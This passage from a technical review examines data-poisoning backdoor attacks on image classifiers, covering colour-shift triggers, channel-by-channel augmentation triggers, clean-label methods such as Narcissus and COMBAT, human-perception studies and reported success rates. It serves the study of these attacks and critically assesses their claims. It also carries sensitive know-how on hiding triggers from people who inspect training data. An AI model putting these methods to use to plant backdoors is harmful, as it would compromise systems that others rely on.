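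A large shift looks wrong, and a very small one is hard for a network to learn. To find a shift between the two, Jiang and colleagues train a surrogate model on poisoned data for a few epochs (passes through the data) and measure its loss on the poisoned images. A low loss suggests that the victim's network will also learn the shift easily. They add a penalty for each similarity threshold that the shift fails to meet:

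e₁ = max(0, λ₁ − PSNR)

e₂ = max(0, λ₂ − SSIM)

e₃ = max(0, LPIPS − λ₃).

Each similarity is an average over pairs of clean and triggered images. A shift that meets all three thresholds always ranks above one that does not. Acceptable shifts are ranked by loss and unacceptable ones by total penalty, with lower values ranking higher in both cases.

The search uses particle swarm optimisation, which starts with many random candidate shifts and repeatedly moves each one towards both the best shift it has reached and the best that any candidate has reached. According to the *Appendix for Color Backdoor* (2023), the search used 200 candidates and 20 rounds, and the surrogate trained for five epochs. The surrogate's architecture always differed from the victim's. For example, AlexNet was the surrogate when the victim was ResNet-18.

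The appendix gives the thresholds for PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS as 0.9, 20 and 0.02. The first two are evidently swapped, since SSIM cannot exceed 1. A PSNR limit of 20 dB allows a root-mean-square change of 25.5 levels out of 255, two and a half times the brightening in the worked example. Many viewers would notice a change that large beside the original, so the PSNR limit alone cannot guarantee imperceptibility. The SSIM and LPIPS limits may exclude some of these changes.

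The experiments used an injection rate of 5 per cent and four datasets, including CIFAR-100 (60,000 small images in 100 classes) and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs). The table gives results in per cent for the LUV colour space, which separates lightness from colour. The last column gives the results when the shift was picked at random instead of found by searching.

| Dataset | Victim network | Benign accuracy, clean model | Benign accuracy, backdoored | Attack success | Attack success, random shift |
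|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 90.05 | 89.77 | 97.55 | 92.02 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 66.86 | 65.86 | 96.27 | 83.54 |
| GTSRB | VGG16 | 93.33 | 93.36 | 99.70 | 91.33 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 71.67 | 69.11 | 98.16 | 87.09 |

A random shift works most of the time, and the search raises the success rate by 5 to 13 percentage points. An exhaustive grid search found slightly stronger triggers on three of the four datasets but took about three times as long. Benign accuracy on ImageNet falls by 2.6 points, which a careful victim might notice.

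At an injection rate of 3 per cent, the success rate was still between 93 and 97 per cent. The choice of colour space sometimes mattered more. On CIFAR-100, success ranged from 82.95 per cent in YCbCr, another space that separates brightness from colour, to 97.84 per cent in XYZ. The appendix reports success above 99 per cent on two greyscale datasets, where the trigger is a small, uniform change of brightness. Such a change would barely affect GMSD, apart from clipping, yet the network learned it. Success exceeded 98 per cent when the trigger was an iPhone torch shining on the object. The colour shift also survived several kinds of image preprocessing better than earlier triggers did.

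Jiang and colleagues supported their claim of naturalness with example pictures but did not test it on human viewers. In the pictures, shifts within the thresholds look more realistic than unrestricted ones. Jiang and colleagues also called the shift imperceptible to a defender who does not know the original image, but by this report's definitions, that is a claim about naturalness.

The labels are a bigger weakness. At an injection rate of 5 per cent, the attacker poisons 2,500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. If these come evenly from all ten classes, 2,250 images from other classes join the 5,000 that belong to the target class, so 31 per cent of the images with the target label are mislabelled. CIFAR-100 also has 50,000 training images but only 500 in each class, so 2,475 mislabelled images would join 500 correct ones, and 83 per cent of the images with the target label would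 be mislabelled. Anyone who looked through that class would notice the wrong labels, even if the colours looked natural.

### What people notice

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) ran the largest test of such claims in *Hide and Seek*. They implemented 20 attacks and applied them to six datasets. Half were backdoors and half were evasion attacks, which alter an image to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. Computer science students at three institutions returned 1,526 questionnaires with 30,369 judgements in total. Each questionnaire showed 20 images or pairs of images, with small images enlarged fourfold.

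The study had three versions. In the first, participants saw an original beside a second image and said whether the two looked identical. In the second, they saw three clean sample images from the dataset, then judged other images one at a time as benign or suspicious. The third was the same as the second but without the samples. The table gives the researchers' average similarity scores for three of the triggers and for untouched images. The last three columns show how often, in per cent, participants called an image different or suspicious.

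| Image | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | LPIPS | Beside the original | Alone, after clean samples | Alone, no samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nashville filter | 12.57 | 0.722 | 0.083 | 98.6 | 33–39 | 33–39 |
| Square patch | 19.01 | 0.874 | 0.072 | 98.9 | 99.1 | 98.6 |
| WaNet warp | 33.61 | 0.983 | 0.003 | 28.5 | 17.8 | 32.6 |
| Untouched | – | – | – | 5.2 | 12.5 | 23.7 |

The Nashville filter, one of the Instagram triggers in *ABS*, is good evidence for the naturalness argument. It changes the image more than the square patch does on all three measures, and nearly everyone saw the difference when the filtered image was next to the original. When it was shown alone, participants suspected it only about a third of the time, though they still noticed the patch. They also suspected many clean images, as the bottom row shows. They flagged filtered images only about one and a half times as often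 as clean ones before seeing samples from the dataset, and roughly three times as often afterward, so a checker who knows what the dataset normally looks like has a better chance of spotting them.

Participants spotted other whole-image changes more often than the filter. Liu and colleagues group the filter with the blended image, Barni and colleagues' brightness ramp, the warp and two others. When participants saw the images alone, they flagged this group about half the time on average, compared with around 90 per cent for patches. Blending and warping were harder to spot in large images than in small ones. Most triggers, whatever their type, were easy to spot in pictures with a plain background.

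PSNR and LPIPS predicted the side-by-side results well. Across all the attacks, the rank correlation between PSNR and the share of people who noticed a change was 0.82, ignoring the sign (1 would mean identical order). For images shown alone, it fell to 0.59 with samples and 0.48 without. LPIPS fell less, from 0.78 side by side to 0.64 with samples and 0.59 without. Liu and colleagues did not include GMSD among their 24 measures. The most similar measure they tested was FSIM, which also compares gradient magnitudes. Its correlations across all the attacks were only 0.27 side by side, 0.03 with samples and 0.10 without. Among the attacks that spread noise over the image, FSIM did much better for images shown alone, at 0.78 with samples and 0.75 without. For the other categories, which include filters and warps, the researchers report only weak correlations between the measures and what people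 noticed. GMSD combines its pixel scores differently from FSIM, so these results may not apply to GMSD.

The averages in *Hide and Seek* also allow a rough check of the Color Backdoor thresholds, which are meant to keep triggers natural. The BadNets patch, a black-and-white square in the corner of the image, would pass the PSNR and SSIM thresholds, with averages of 25.21 dB and 0.953. It would fail only the LPIPS threshold, with an average of 0.034.

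WaNet's own test, described earlier, is less favourable to natural-looking triggers. The 40 participants were wrong 28 per cent of the time overall, taking 38.6 per cent of the warped road signs for genuine and 17.4 per cent of the genuine ones for warped. The two warped images they caught most often were of a round sign that was no longer quite round and a sign with a slightly curved edge. People know what shape a road sign should be, so the same warp might be harder to see on a tree. The reflection trigger, designed to resemble a common flaw in photographs, fooled these forewarned participants only 2.3 per cent of the time.

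Further studies tested other kinds of triggers. Xiang and colleagues briefed 20 people on typical triggers and showed them 200 groups of five images per dataset, with one poisoned image in each group. The participants did no better than the 20 per cent success rate expected from guessing. In *Megatron* (2024), a clean-label attack on vision transformers (a newer type of image network), more than half of the poisoned images scored above 4.9 out of 5 for similarity to the original. Volunteers also tried to pick the poisoned image from each pair. For about half of the images, they were right less than 48 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing, but this result doesn't show how easily they identified the other half.

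*Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023) used everyday objects as triggers and a better comparison for measuring naturalness. Its 40 participants had to distinguish ten pictures with an artificially added harness from ten that originally contained one. An equivalent test for a colour trigger would mix poisoned images with photographs that naturally have a strong tint.

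None of these studies tested a trigger that combines several augmentations. The Nashville filter comes closest, because it changes colour and contrast together. But people use that filter to make photographs look attractive, while an attacker who combines augmentations so that a network can learn them easily may produce much odder images.

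## Combining augmentations across the colour channels

A digital colour photograph consists of three pictures laid over one another, one each for red, green and blue, and software can edit each of these channels separately. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Inconspicuous Data Augmentation Based Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, use this to build a trigger out of several augmentations. They apply different augmentations to the three channels independently, and the combined result is the trigger. In symbols,

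T(x) = (A₁(x_R; s₁), A₂(x_G; s₂), A₃(x_B; s₃)),

where x_R, x_G and x_B are the channels of image x, each A is an augmentation and each s its strength. The attack is dirty-label. (This is a different group from the Xu and colleagues who wrote *BATT*.)

In their abstract, Xu and colleagues outline the method and report the main results, but they do not name the augmentations or give their strengths. They also mention no ablations, tests that remove one part of a method at a time to see how much it contributes.

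Color Backdoor is a closely related attack. In RGB space, its colour shift amounts to applying the same operation to each channel at different strengths. Jiang and colleagues report very high success rates for this version at an injection rate of 5 per cent, so a network can learn a trigger made of separate channel edits. Xu and colleagues also let the type of operation differ between channels.

### An illustrative example

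The operations in this example are chosen for illustration and may not be the ones that Xu and colleagues used. Take four neighbouring pixels in a row that crosses the edge between a dark grey wall and a light grey one. A grey pixel has equal amounts of red, green and blue, so all three values are 60 on the dark side and 180 on the light side. The attacker makes three edits:

- Red: raise the contrast by 10 per cent around a middle value of 120.
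- Green: add 6 to every pixel.
- Blue: blur slightly, replacing each value with 80 per cent of itself plus 10 per cent of each horizontal neighbour.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, every channel | 60 | 60 | 180 | 180 |
| Red after the contrast change | 54 | 54 | 186 | 186 |
| Green after brightening | 66 | 66 | 186 | 186 |
| Blue after blurring | 60 | 72 | 168 | 180 |
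| Every channel, if all three edits apply to the whole image | 60 | 73 | 179 | 192 |

Editing the channels separately changes each value by at most 12 levels out of 255, but the pixels are no longer grey. Pixel 1 is faintly green because the contrast change lowers red in dark areas while the brightening raises green. Pixel 4 is very slightly yellow. The edge has a bluish pixel on the dark side and a yellowish one on the light side because only the blue channel is blurred.

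If the attacker applies the same three edits one after another to the whole image, the edge becomes lighter and softer but every pixel stays grey. Many genuine photographs look like that. Far fewer have greenish shadows, nearly neutral highlights and coloured fringes along the edges, although some camera lenses produce fringes.

Applying only one operation to each channel also makes augmentations easier for the attacker to combine, because the operations can't interfere with each other and their order doesn't matter. When operations share a channel, one can partly undo another, as when sharpening reduces a blur, and changing their order can change the result.

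### Tuning the strength

Xu and colleagues tune the strengths with GMSD, the measure of uneven damage to edges described earlier, as an objective check on imperceptibility. They don't give the exact rule in the abstract. A simple one would be to set a limit g for each augmentation A and use the strongest setting that stays within it:

s* = max{s : GMSD(x, A(x; s)) ≤ g}.

Choosing a trigger by GMSD alone would require only the images but, unlike Color Backdoor's surrogate model, would not estimate how easily a network will learn the trigger. The attacker could end up with a trigger that is well hidden but hard to learn.

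GMSD does not measure colour, which matters here because the attacker edits the colour channels. It works on a greyscale copy of the image, a weighted average of roughly 30 per cent red, 59 per cent green and 11 per cent blue. In the example, the brightness difference that GMSD's horizontal filter measures at the two middle pixels rises only from 120 to about 122. The greyscale copy therefore looks almost undamaged, even though the grey edge now has several colours. Blue counts for so little in the average that an attacker could alter it heavily without raising the score much.

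Computing GMSD on each channel separately would detect more changes. The blur creates a difference of 12 levels in the blue channel at pixels 1 and 4, where the original had none. But adding a constant to one channel would still not affect the score unless pixels clipped, so a strong tint could go undetected by either version. In their abstract, Xu and colleagues do not specify which version they used or mention any test with human viewers, so a low GMSD is weak evidence that the colours of their poisoned images look right.

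### What combining could add

A single ordinary transformation already had a success rate close to 100 per cent in most of the tests by Rance and colleagues, so combining augmentations can add little to it, at least for an attacker who can change labels. If combining augmentations helps, it must do so in another way, such as by making the trigger less visible, requiring fewer poisoned images or providing a larger choice of triggers.

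One possible benefit is that a combination is rarer in clean photographs than any of its parts. Plenty of pictures have high contrast in red or a soft blue channel, but few have both along with a brighter green channel. Wu and colleagues' calculation for tilted road signs extends to this case. Suppose that each channel has one measurable property, such as its contrast, which varies between clean images with standard deviation σ and independently of the other channels. The trigger shifts this property by b in n channels. For an image shifted by exactly that amount, the probability p that an ideal classifier assigns the target label satisfies

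ln[p / (1 − p)] = ln[ρ / (1 − ρ)] + nb² / (2σ²),

where ρ is again the injection rate. At an injection rate of 1 per cent, a shift of 2σ in one channel gives a p of only 7 per cent. The same shift in all three channels gives 80 per cent. That is better than a single shift of 3σ, which gives 48 per cent.

Under the formula, three shifts of b/√3 have the same effect on p as one shift of b, so each operation can be about 42 per cent weaker. The squared shifts still add up to b², so a measure based on squared error, such as PSNR, would rate the two triggers about equally. The attacker gains only if people are worse at noticing three small changes than one large one.

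The assumption that the channels vary independently is unrealistic, and correcting it strengthens the case for editing them separately. Red, green and blue often brighten together, as when the sun comes out, and red rises while green falls much less often. If the correlation between any two channels is 0.9, again a figure chosen for illustration, a change that moves the channels in different directions without altering their average adds 28 times as much to the log odds as an equally large change that moves all three together. Applying different operations to different channels tends to move them in different directions, whereas an ordinary brightness change moves them together.

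A relation between the colours that is rare enough for a network to pick out may also look odd to people, who have seen a great many photographs. The rarity that helps the attacker can therefore make the images look less natural.

These arguments about rarity and weaker operations are inferences. Testing them would require comparing a composite trigger with single augmentations at the same injection rate and the same level of visible change. Xu and colleagues report no such comparison in the abstract.

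### More triggers for more labels

They do claim one benefit directly, that an attacker can create "a rich set of composite triggers" for different target labels. With k operations available for each of three channels, there are k³ possible assignments. Five operations give 125, compared with five triggers if each operation applies to the whole image. If the three channels must all receive different operations, 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 remain. If channels can share operations, allowing m strengths for each operation raises the total to (km)³, so five operations at two strengths give 1,000. If leaving a channel alone counts as one of the operations, the attacker has to subtract the one assignment that changes nothing.

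With only a few operations, an attacker could in principle give every class its own trigger and choose later which class the network predicts. Three operations give 27 assignments, more than the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and four give 64, more than the 43 classes of GTSRB.

The number of usable triggers is probably much smaller than k³. Networks often respond to settings near the one they learned, as they did with rotation, so two composites that differ only in a slight blur of the blue channel might activate the same target label. The number also depends on the images, because a blur does almost nothing to a picture with few edges.

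Poisoning for several labels also takes more images. If an attacker needed 1 per cent of the training set for each of CIFAR-10's ten labels, the total would be 10 per cent, about the rate that Xu and colleagues criticise as typical of earlier attacks. In their abstract, they do not say how many triggers they put into one network or whether their 1 per cent covers one label or several.

### Does the network learn the combination?

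Every poisoned image contains all three channel edits, but the network doesn't have to learn all three. If the green tint in the shadows is easy to detect, the network can assign the target label from the tint alone and ignore the blurred blue channel. The same kind of shortcut appeared with the black corners of rotated images and the purple tint of the sunset pictures. The backdoor would still score well in a standard test, because the triggered test images have all three edits too, but it would also activate on any clean photograph that happened to have the feature the network had learned.

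A different way of combining triggers avoids this. Experiments for *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) added one of three small triggers, picked at random, to each poisoned training image, and added all three to the test images to reinforce the signal. Each trigger was the only one present on some poisoned images, so training encouraged the network to learn all three. The drawback is that any one of them may be enough to activate the backdoor, whereas composite triggers are attractive because their parts should be harmless separately.

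An attacker who wanted the network to require the full combination could borrow from BATT, which adds slightly rotated images with correct labels. Here, the attacker would add correctly labelled images with only one or two edited channels. Training for several target labels might have a similar effect. If two composites share the same red and green operations but use different ones on blue, and the attacker assigns them to different labels, the network must use the blue channel to tell the labels apart.

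Researchers could check whether a network has learned the combination by editing one colour channel of the test images at a time. If the success rate stayed above 90 per cent with only green edited, the other two operations would add little to the trigger. Without such a test, a high success rate shows that the composite works as a trigger but doesn't establish that the network has learned it as a combination.

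### Results

For the CIFAR-10 and GTSRB datasets, Xu and colleagues used a pre-activation ResNet-18, a variant of the standard 18-layer network that changes the order of operations within each block. For a version of ImageNet reduced to ten classes, they used EfficientNet-B0, a compact network that needs relatively little computation.

At an injection rate of 1 per cent, or 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, attack success was above 97 per cent on these networks and benign accuracy fell by less than 0.6 per cent. If that drop is in percentage points, the backdoored network misclassified fewer than 60 extra images out of the 10,000 in the CIFAR-10 test set. A victim would struggle to distinguish a loss this small from the normal variation between training runs.

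Xu and colleagues contrast their 1 per cent injection rate with the roughly 10 per cent that they think most backdoor attacks need. This overstates their advantage a little, because BATT and the main Color Backdoor experiments used 5 per cent, and the JPEG trigger of Yang and colleagues reached 100 per cent success on CIFAR-10 at 1 per cent. Color Backdoor is the closer comparison because it also recolours the picture, and it succeeded between 93 and 97 per cent of the time at a 3 per cent injection rate. The composite trigger appears to do better at a third of that rate, but the two groups used different networks and different limits on visible change, so combining operations may not be the reason.

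Poisoning fewer images also leaves fewer wrong labels to find. If the 500 CIFAR-10 images come evenly from all ten classes, 450 of them carry a false label. The target class has 5,000 correctly labelled images, so about 8 per cent of all images with that label are wrong. The same calculation for Color Backdoor gives 31 per cent. Someone who checked 50 images with the target label would still expect to find about four mistakes. The clean-label attack that the same group published a year later avoids this weakness.

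The ImageNet result is useful because ImageNet photographs are much more detailed than 32-by-32 images, so a person has a better chance of noticing an unnatural tint or fringe. However, reducing the dataset to ten classes makes classification easier than on the full dataset.

Xu and Chang (2022) also presented the work as *Stealthy and robust backdoor attack on deep neural networks based on data augmentation* at the Asian Hardware Oriented Security and Trust Symposium, held in Singapore on 14–16 December 2022 according to IEEE CEDA's event page. Their summary opens with the same description of the method, including the three colour channels and the tuning with GMSD, so the paper is best read as covering the same attack rather than as an independent replication.

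### The test on an edge device

Xu and colleagues were particularly interested in edge devices, which run a neural network locally, for example inside a camera, instead of sending the data to a server. Companies that build these devices often install networks that someone else has trained, and these networks could contain a backdoor.

They ran their backdoored networks on an Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, a small USB device that speeds up neural networks but does not train them. A developer trains the network on an ordinary computer, converts it with Intel's OpenVINO software and loads the result onto the stick. The experiment therefore tested whether the backdoor survives conversion to different hardware, and it did, with attack success again above 97 per cent.

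This is unsurprising, because conversion changes the network very little. The stick calculates with 16-bit numbers, and rounding a weight to 16 bits normally changes it by at most about 0.05 per cent. A conversion that preserves the network's ability to recognise road signs will probably preserve a well-learned backdoor too. Xu, Liu and colleagues ran a harder version of this test in their later paper, *An Imperceptible Data Augmentation Based Blackbox Clean-Label Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2023), where they first removed some of the network's weights and stored the rest less precisely.

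On a working device, an attacker can activate some backdoors physically, by tilting a road sign or shining a torch on an object so that the camera records the trigger. A tinted filter over the lens could weaken one colour, but no simple object placed in front of a camera blurs only the blue channel or raises the contrast only in red. To use triggers like these, the attacker would need to edit the digital image before it reaches the network. That is easy on a website that accepts uploaded photographs and much harder on a sealed camera that sends its pictures straight to the chip.

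## Combining augmentations without changing the labels

Xu and colleagues' channel-by-channel trigger depends on false labels. A clean-label attack uses correct labels, but this makes the network less likely to learn the trigger. If a picture labelled "aeroplane" shows an aeroplane, the network can learn the label from the wings and ignore an odd tint.

The usual training loss shows how much weaker the signal becomes. For each image the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network currently gives to the image's label. Each training step pushes up the network's score for that label in proportion to 1 − p. Suppose a partly trained network already recognises aeroplanes and gives a tinted aeroplane a p of 0.99. The push is then 0.01. If the network gives a tinted frog labelled "aeroplane" a p of 0.01, the push is 0.99, which is 99 times as strong. Nothing else about the frog fits the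 label, so much of that push goes into learning the tint.

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, tried the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 with correct labels. Even when they poisoned 1,250 images, a quarter of the target class, the success rate exceeded 50 per cent for only one of the ten classes. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *NARCISSUS*, compared attacks with false and correct labels, using 25 poisoned images. The patch succeeded 88.12 per cent of the time with false labels and 2.60 per cent with correct ones. The blended trigger succeeded 77.99 per cent of the time with false labels and 1.40 per cent with correct ones.

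Some triggers do work with correct labels, such as the heavy JPEG compression used by Yang, Nguyen and colleagues. One possible reason is that the compression also removes detail, which makes the object harder to recognise, so the network relies more on the artefacts.

### Making the content harder to learn

Turner and colleagues used this idea deliberately. Before adding the patch, they altered each image so that a network would struggle to classify it but a person would still agree with the label. The patch then became the easiest way for the network to reduce its loss.

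They had two ways of altering the images. The first used a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that produces images from short lists of numbers. They found the numbers that best reproduced an image of the target class, moved them a fifth of the way towards those of an image from another class, and generated the result. The second method used adversarial perturbations, small changes that push a classifier towards the wrong answer. With L as the loss of a separately trained classifier, they looked for

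x_adv = argmax L(x′, y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

They searched within a distance ε of the original for the image x′ that the classifier was least likely to label correctly. They set ε to 300, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes in colour values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so this allows a root-mean-square change of about 5.4 levels out of 255.

With 75 poisoned images, the second method succeeded more than half the time on five of the ten classes. Without the perturbations, the attack was ineffective below 300 images. Turner and colleagues also made the patch fainter, changing each of its pixels by only 16 levels, and the attack then needed at least 300 images. But when they used the full-strength patch on the test images, success rates above 20 per cent rose to nearly 100 per cent.

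They checked the explanation by measuring the loss on the poisoned images during training. With the patch, the loss was no higher than on clean images. When they removed the patch, the loss stayed high throughout, so the network was relying on the patch to classify these images.

The GAN method worked less well, probably because, as Turner and colleagues suggest, its images were blurry and had few clear features of any class. A network needs only a weak link between trigger and label to classify such an image, too weak to override the clear content of a test image. Adversarial perturbations add features of another class, so the trigger has to outweigh them during training. In a further test, a little random noise made the attack stronger and a lot made it weaker, which fits this explanation. An attacker who used heavy blur in a composite trigger could run into the same problem.

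### Mixing the clean and augmented images

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Imperceptible Data Augmentation Based Blackbox Clean-Label Backdoor Attack*, combine several augmentations and vary their strength across the picture. They do this by interpolating between the clean image x and its augmented version A(x). In symbols, which are not necessarily theirs,

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · A(x).

Here m is a map with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where m is 0, the image stays the same, and where m is 1, it gets the full augmentation. For example, a pixel with an original value of 100, an augmented value of 140 and an m of 0.25 gets a new value of 110.

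For some augmentations, the mix is a milder version of the same edit. Raising the contrast by 20 per cent and mixing in half of the result gives a contrast increase of 10 per cent. Mixing a blurred image with the original also gives a weaker blur. But mixing a rotated or shifted image with the original leaves a faint double image along the edges. If a shift puts a light pixel of value 180 where the original has a dark one of 60, an m of 0.3 gives a grey pixel of 96. The formula therefore suits changes of colour, contrast and sharpness better than changes of geometry.

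Xu and colleagues repeatedly adjust the mix based on how much the image can change before the perceptual loss, a measure of visible difference, becomes too high. They also consider the salience of the augmented features, meaning how strongly those features affect the network's activation for the target class. The first factor tends to reduce m where people would notice a change, and the second tends to raise it where a change would help the network learn the trigger.

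A simplified model shows how the two might balance. Suppose that the full augmentation changes a pixel by Δ levels, so the mix changes it by mΔ. Let the benefit to the attacker be g · mΔ, where g is the saliency, and let the visible cost be w · (mΔ)², where w is the viewer's sensitivity at that point. Benefit minus cost is greatest at

m = g / (2wΔ),

or at 1 if this value is larger. Take a photograph of an aeroplane above a field, with Δ = 20 and g = 32 everywhere. If w is 1 in the grass, where texture hides small changes, m is 0.8 and the pixels change by 16 levels. If w is 4 in the smooth sky, m is 0.2 and they change by only 4. Doubling the saliency of the sky would raise its m to 0.4. The actual method works by iteration and may use a quite different rule.

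Saliency could help the attacker in two ways. The attacker could change the parts of the picture that the network uses to recognise an aeroplane, which could make the content harder to learn, as in Turner and colleagues' attack. Or the attacker could favour augmentations that themselves look like evidence for the target class, so that the trigger and the content support the same label. Xu and colleagues' description fits the second reading slightly better, but both require a network that can measure saliency. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the victim's model and would have to use a surrogate.

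However, varying m from image to image makes the trigger harder to learn. A network learns a trigger by finding what the poisoned images have in common, and an edit that is strong in the grass of one picture and in the clouds of another is less consistent than a fixed pattern. According to *BAAT*, which proposes another clean-label attack, existing triggers that differ between images have little effect when the attacker poisons only the target class. The attacker also needs a way to choose m for test images from other classes, which may lack the target class's features.

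Xu and colleagues claim that, compared with the best earlier clean-label attacks, theirs needs a lower injection rate, hides the poisoned images better, succeeds more often and resists defences better, while keeping benign accuracy high. Their abstract gives no figures for these comparisons and does not name the augmentations, the earlier attacks or any ablations. The claims are plausible, but they do not show how much each part of the method contributes.

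The group also repeated its earlier test on the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2 after pruning the network (removing weights that contribute little) and quantising it (storing the rest with fewer bits). Either step could damage a backdoor that depended on many small weights. Xu and colleagues report similar success rates before and after compression. If they quantised to 16 bits, that step would make the test no harder than the 2022 one, because the stick already calculates with 16-bit numbers. The result would then depend mainly on how many weights they pruned.

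### What a low injection rate hides

A claim that an attack needs a lower injection rate is hard to assess without the number of poisoned images and the size of the target class. In CIFAR-10, 25 poisoned images are 0.05 per cent of the training set but 0.5 per cent of the target class, so the same attack looks ten times smaller when measured against the whole training set.

In a dataset with k classes of equal size, the poisoned share of the target class is k times the injection rate. Poisoning 1 per cent of the dataset therefore means poisoning a tenth of the target class in CIFAR-10 and all of it in CIFAR-100.

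The poisoned share of the target class matters when someone checks the data class by class, and it also affects the network. When Turner and colleagues poisoned every image of the target class, the network relied on the trigger so heavily that it misclassified the whole class when the trigger was absent. Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend reporting benign accuracy for the target class separately. In CIFAR-10, misclassifying every image of one class lowers overall accuracy by only ten percentage points, and the average might not reveal a smaller loss confined to one class.

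### Narcissus: a trigger that resembles the target class

Turner and colleagues weakened the content so that it would compete less with the trigger. Zeng and colleagues instead designed a trigger that the network would treat as strong evidence for the target class. They look for a single pattern δ that, when added to images of the target class, makes a surrogate model more confident in the correct label:

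δ* = argmin Σ L(f(x + δ), t) over all allowed δ.

Here f is the surrogate, t is the target label, and the sum runs over the target-class images x. During training, no pixel value may change by more than 16 levels. The attacker needs images of the target class and some public images related to the victim's task, but nothing from the victim's other classes. For CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues trained the surrogate first on Tiny-ImageNet and then briefly on the CIFAR-10 target class. Tiny-ImageNet is a collection of small photographs from 200 classes.

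With 25 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 97.36 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10. On a dataset of celebrity faces, it succeeded 99.89 per cent of the time with only three. For both results, Zeng and colleagues strengthened the trigger on the test images, as Chen and colleagues had done with blended faces. Zeng and colleagues tripled it, so that it could change a pixel value by up to 48 levels. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well the backdoor works when the test images must also look untouched.

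### COMBAT: training the trigger and the surrogate together

*COMBAT* (Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues, AAAI 2024) trains a network to generate a different trigger for each image. Training alternates between two steps. A surrogate model first trains on data poisoned with the current triggers, as the victim's network would. The generator then changes its triggers so that the surrogate more often gives triggered images the target label. The attacker needs the whole training set, the generator, the surrogate and a separate classifier trained on clean data.

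On CIFAR-10, this attack succeeded 97.73 per cent of the time with changes of at most 10 levels and an injection rate of 5 per cent, which is 2,500 images, or half of the target class. With 25 images and a limit of 16 levels, it succeeded 72.31 per cent of the time. Huynh and colleagues also reran Narcissus in this second setting without strengthening the trigger on the test images, and it succeeded 47.86 per cent of the time.

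The attack usually still worked when the victim used a different kind of network from the surrogate. On CIFAR-10, its success rate was above 97 per cent against two other convolutional networks and 87.10 per cent against a vision transformer. But on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the transformer gave the target label to only 23.11 per cent of triggered images. Xiang and colleagues later found that COMBAT also had low success rates when they applied it directly to images from a generative model.

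The separate clean classifier deals with a problem that might also affect augmentation triggers. A generator trained only to produce the target label tends to find adversarial perturbations, which fool even unpoisoned networks. When Huynh and colleagues left the clean classifier out, the triggers produced the target label 94.72 per cent of the time on a poisoned network and 91.29 per cent on an unpoisoned one, so the poisoning contributed almost nothing. With the clean classifier, the rate on the unpoisoned network fell to 6.60 per cent. Anyone who selects augmentations for their effect on the target class, as Xu and colleagues do, needs the same comparison with an unpoisoned network.

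### Choosing images that are already hard

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Wicked Oddities*, presented at the ICLR conference, leave the trigger alone and choose more carefully which images to poison. Their attacker supplies one class of a larger dataset and sees none of the others. To find images that a network will struggle with, they run the class through a feature extractor, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers z, and compute

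s(x) = (1/k) Σ d(x, xᵢ), with d(x, xᵢ) = 1 − z·zᵢ / (‖z‖ ‖zᵢ‖).

The sum runs over the k images in the class that are most similar to x, with k = 50 in the experiments. A high score means an image looks unlike the rest of its class, as an aeroplane photographed from an odd angle might, and the attacker poisons the highest-scoring images. The extractor can be any suitable pretrained model. In a second version, the attacker trains a surrogate model on unrelated public images and poisons the images on which the surrogate's loss is highest.

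They used an extractor trained on ImageNet to choose 250 CIFAR-10 images to poison. This raised the success of the BadNets patch from 30.81 to 90.01 per cent, and that of Barni and colleagues' stripes from 50.28 to 81.65 per cent. When they applied the method to Narcissus with 25 images, success was 13.06 per cent for easy images, 56.16 per cent for random ones and 89.65 per cent for hard ones, so the choice of images made more difference than many changes of trigger do.

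The gains were smaller on GTSRB, whose road signs are unlike the photographs the extractors learned from. With 5 per cent of the class poisoned, the patch trigger's success rate stayed below 11 per cent no matter how Nguyen and colleagues chose the images. In one test of the second version with the blended trigger, the success rate fell from 24.89 to 16.58 per cent.

This method works with any trigger, so it could be combined with augmentation triggers. But the images that look least like the rest of their class are also the ones a person checking the data might examine most closely.

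### Checkerboard: a trigger from a formula

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, derive a trigger without any images or models. (They are a different group from the Yang and colleagues who used JPEG compression.) They start from the idea that a trigger is easy to detect if it changes an image in a way that natural photographs rarely vary. For a pattern δ of strength α, they measure this as

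(α² / 2) δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ,

where the matrix Σ describes how the pixel values of natural images vary together. The inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives the most weight to the rarest kinds of variation.

The attacker has no data from which to estimate Σ, so Yang and colleagues assume only that neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness. If gᵢ, between −1 and 1, is the brightness change at pixel i, the quantity to maximise then takes the form

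c Σ gᵢ² + Σ wᵢⱼ (gᵢ − gⱼ)².

The first sum is over all pixels, the second is over pairs of neighbours, and c and the weights wᵢⱼ are positive. Both sums are largest when every gᵢ is 1 or −1 and neighbouring pixels have opposite signs, which produces a checkerboard with squares one pixel wide.

The attacker still needs images of the target class to poison, but no surrogate and no other data. With 20 CIFAR-10 images and changes of 10 levels, the success rate reached 95.72 per cent. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, it was above 83 per cent with changes of 16 levels and an injection rate of 0.4 per cent. That rate corresponds to 520 images, or 40 per cent of the target class if the classes are equal in size.

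The derivation is also relevant to triggers that edit the colour channels separately. Without the restriction to brightness, the measure may favour unusual colour combinations, which agrees with the earlier calculation that moving red, green and blue in different directions is rare in photographs. Yang and colleagues still exclude such patterns because rare colours may not give every type of network a stable cue. A composite colour trigger could therefore be statistically distinctive but transfer poorly from the attacker's surrogate to the victim's network.

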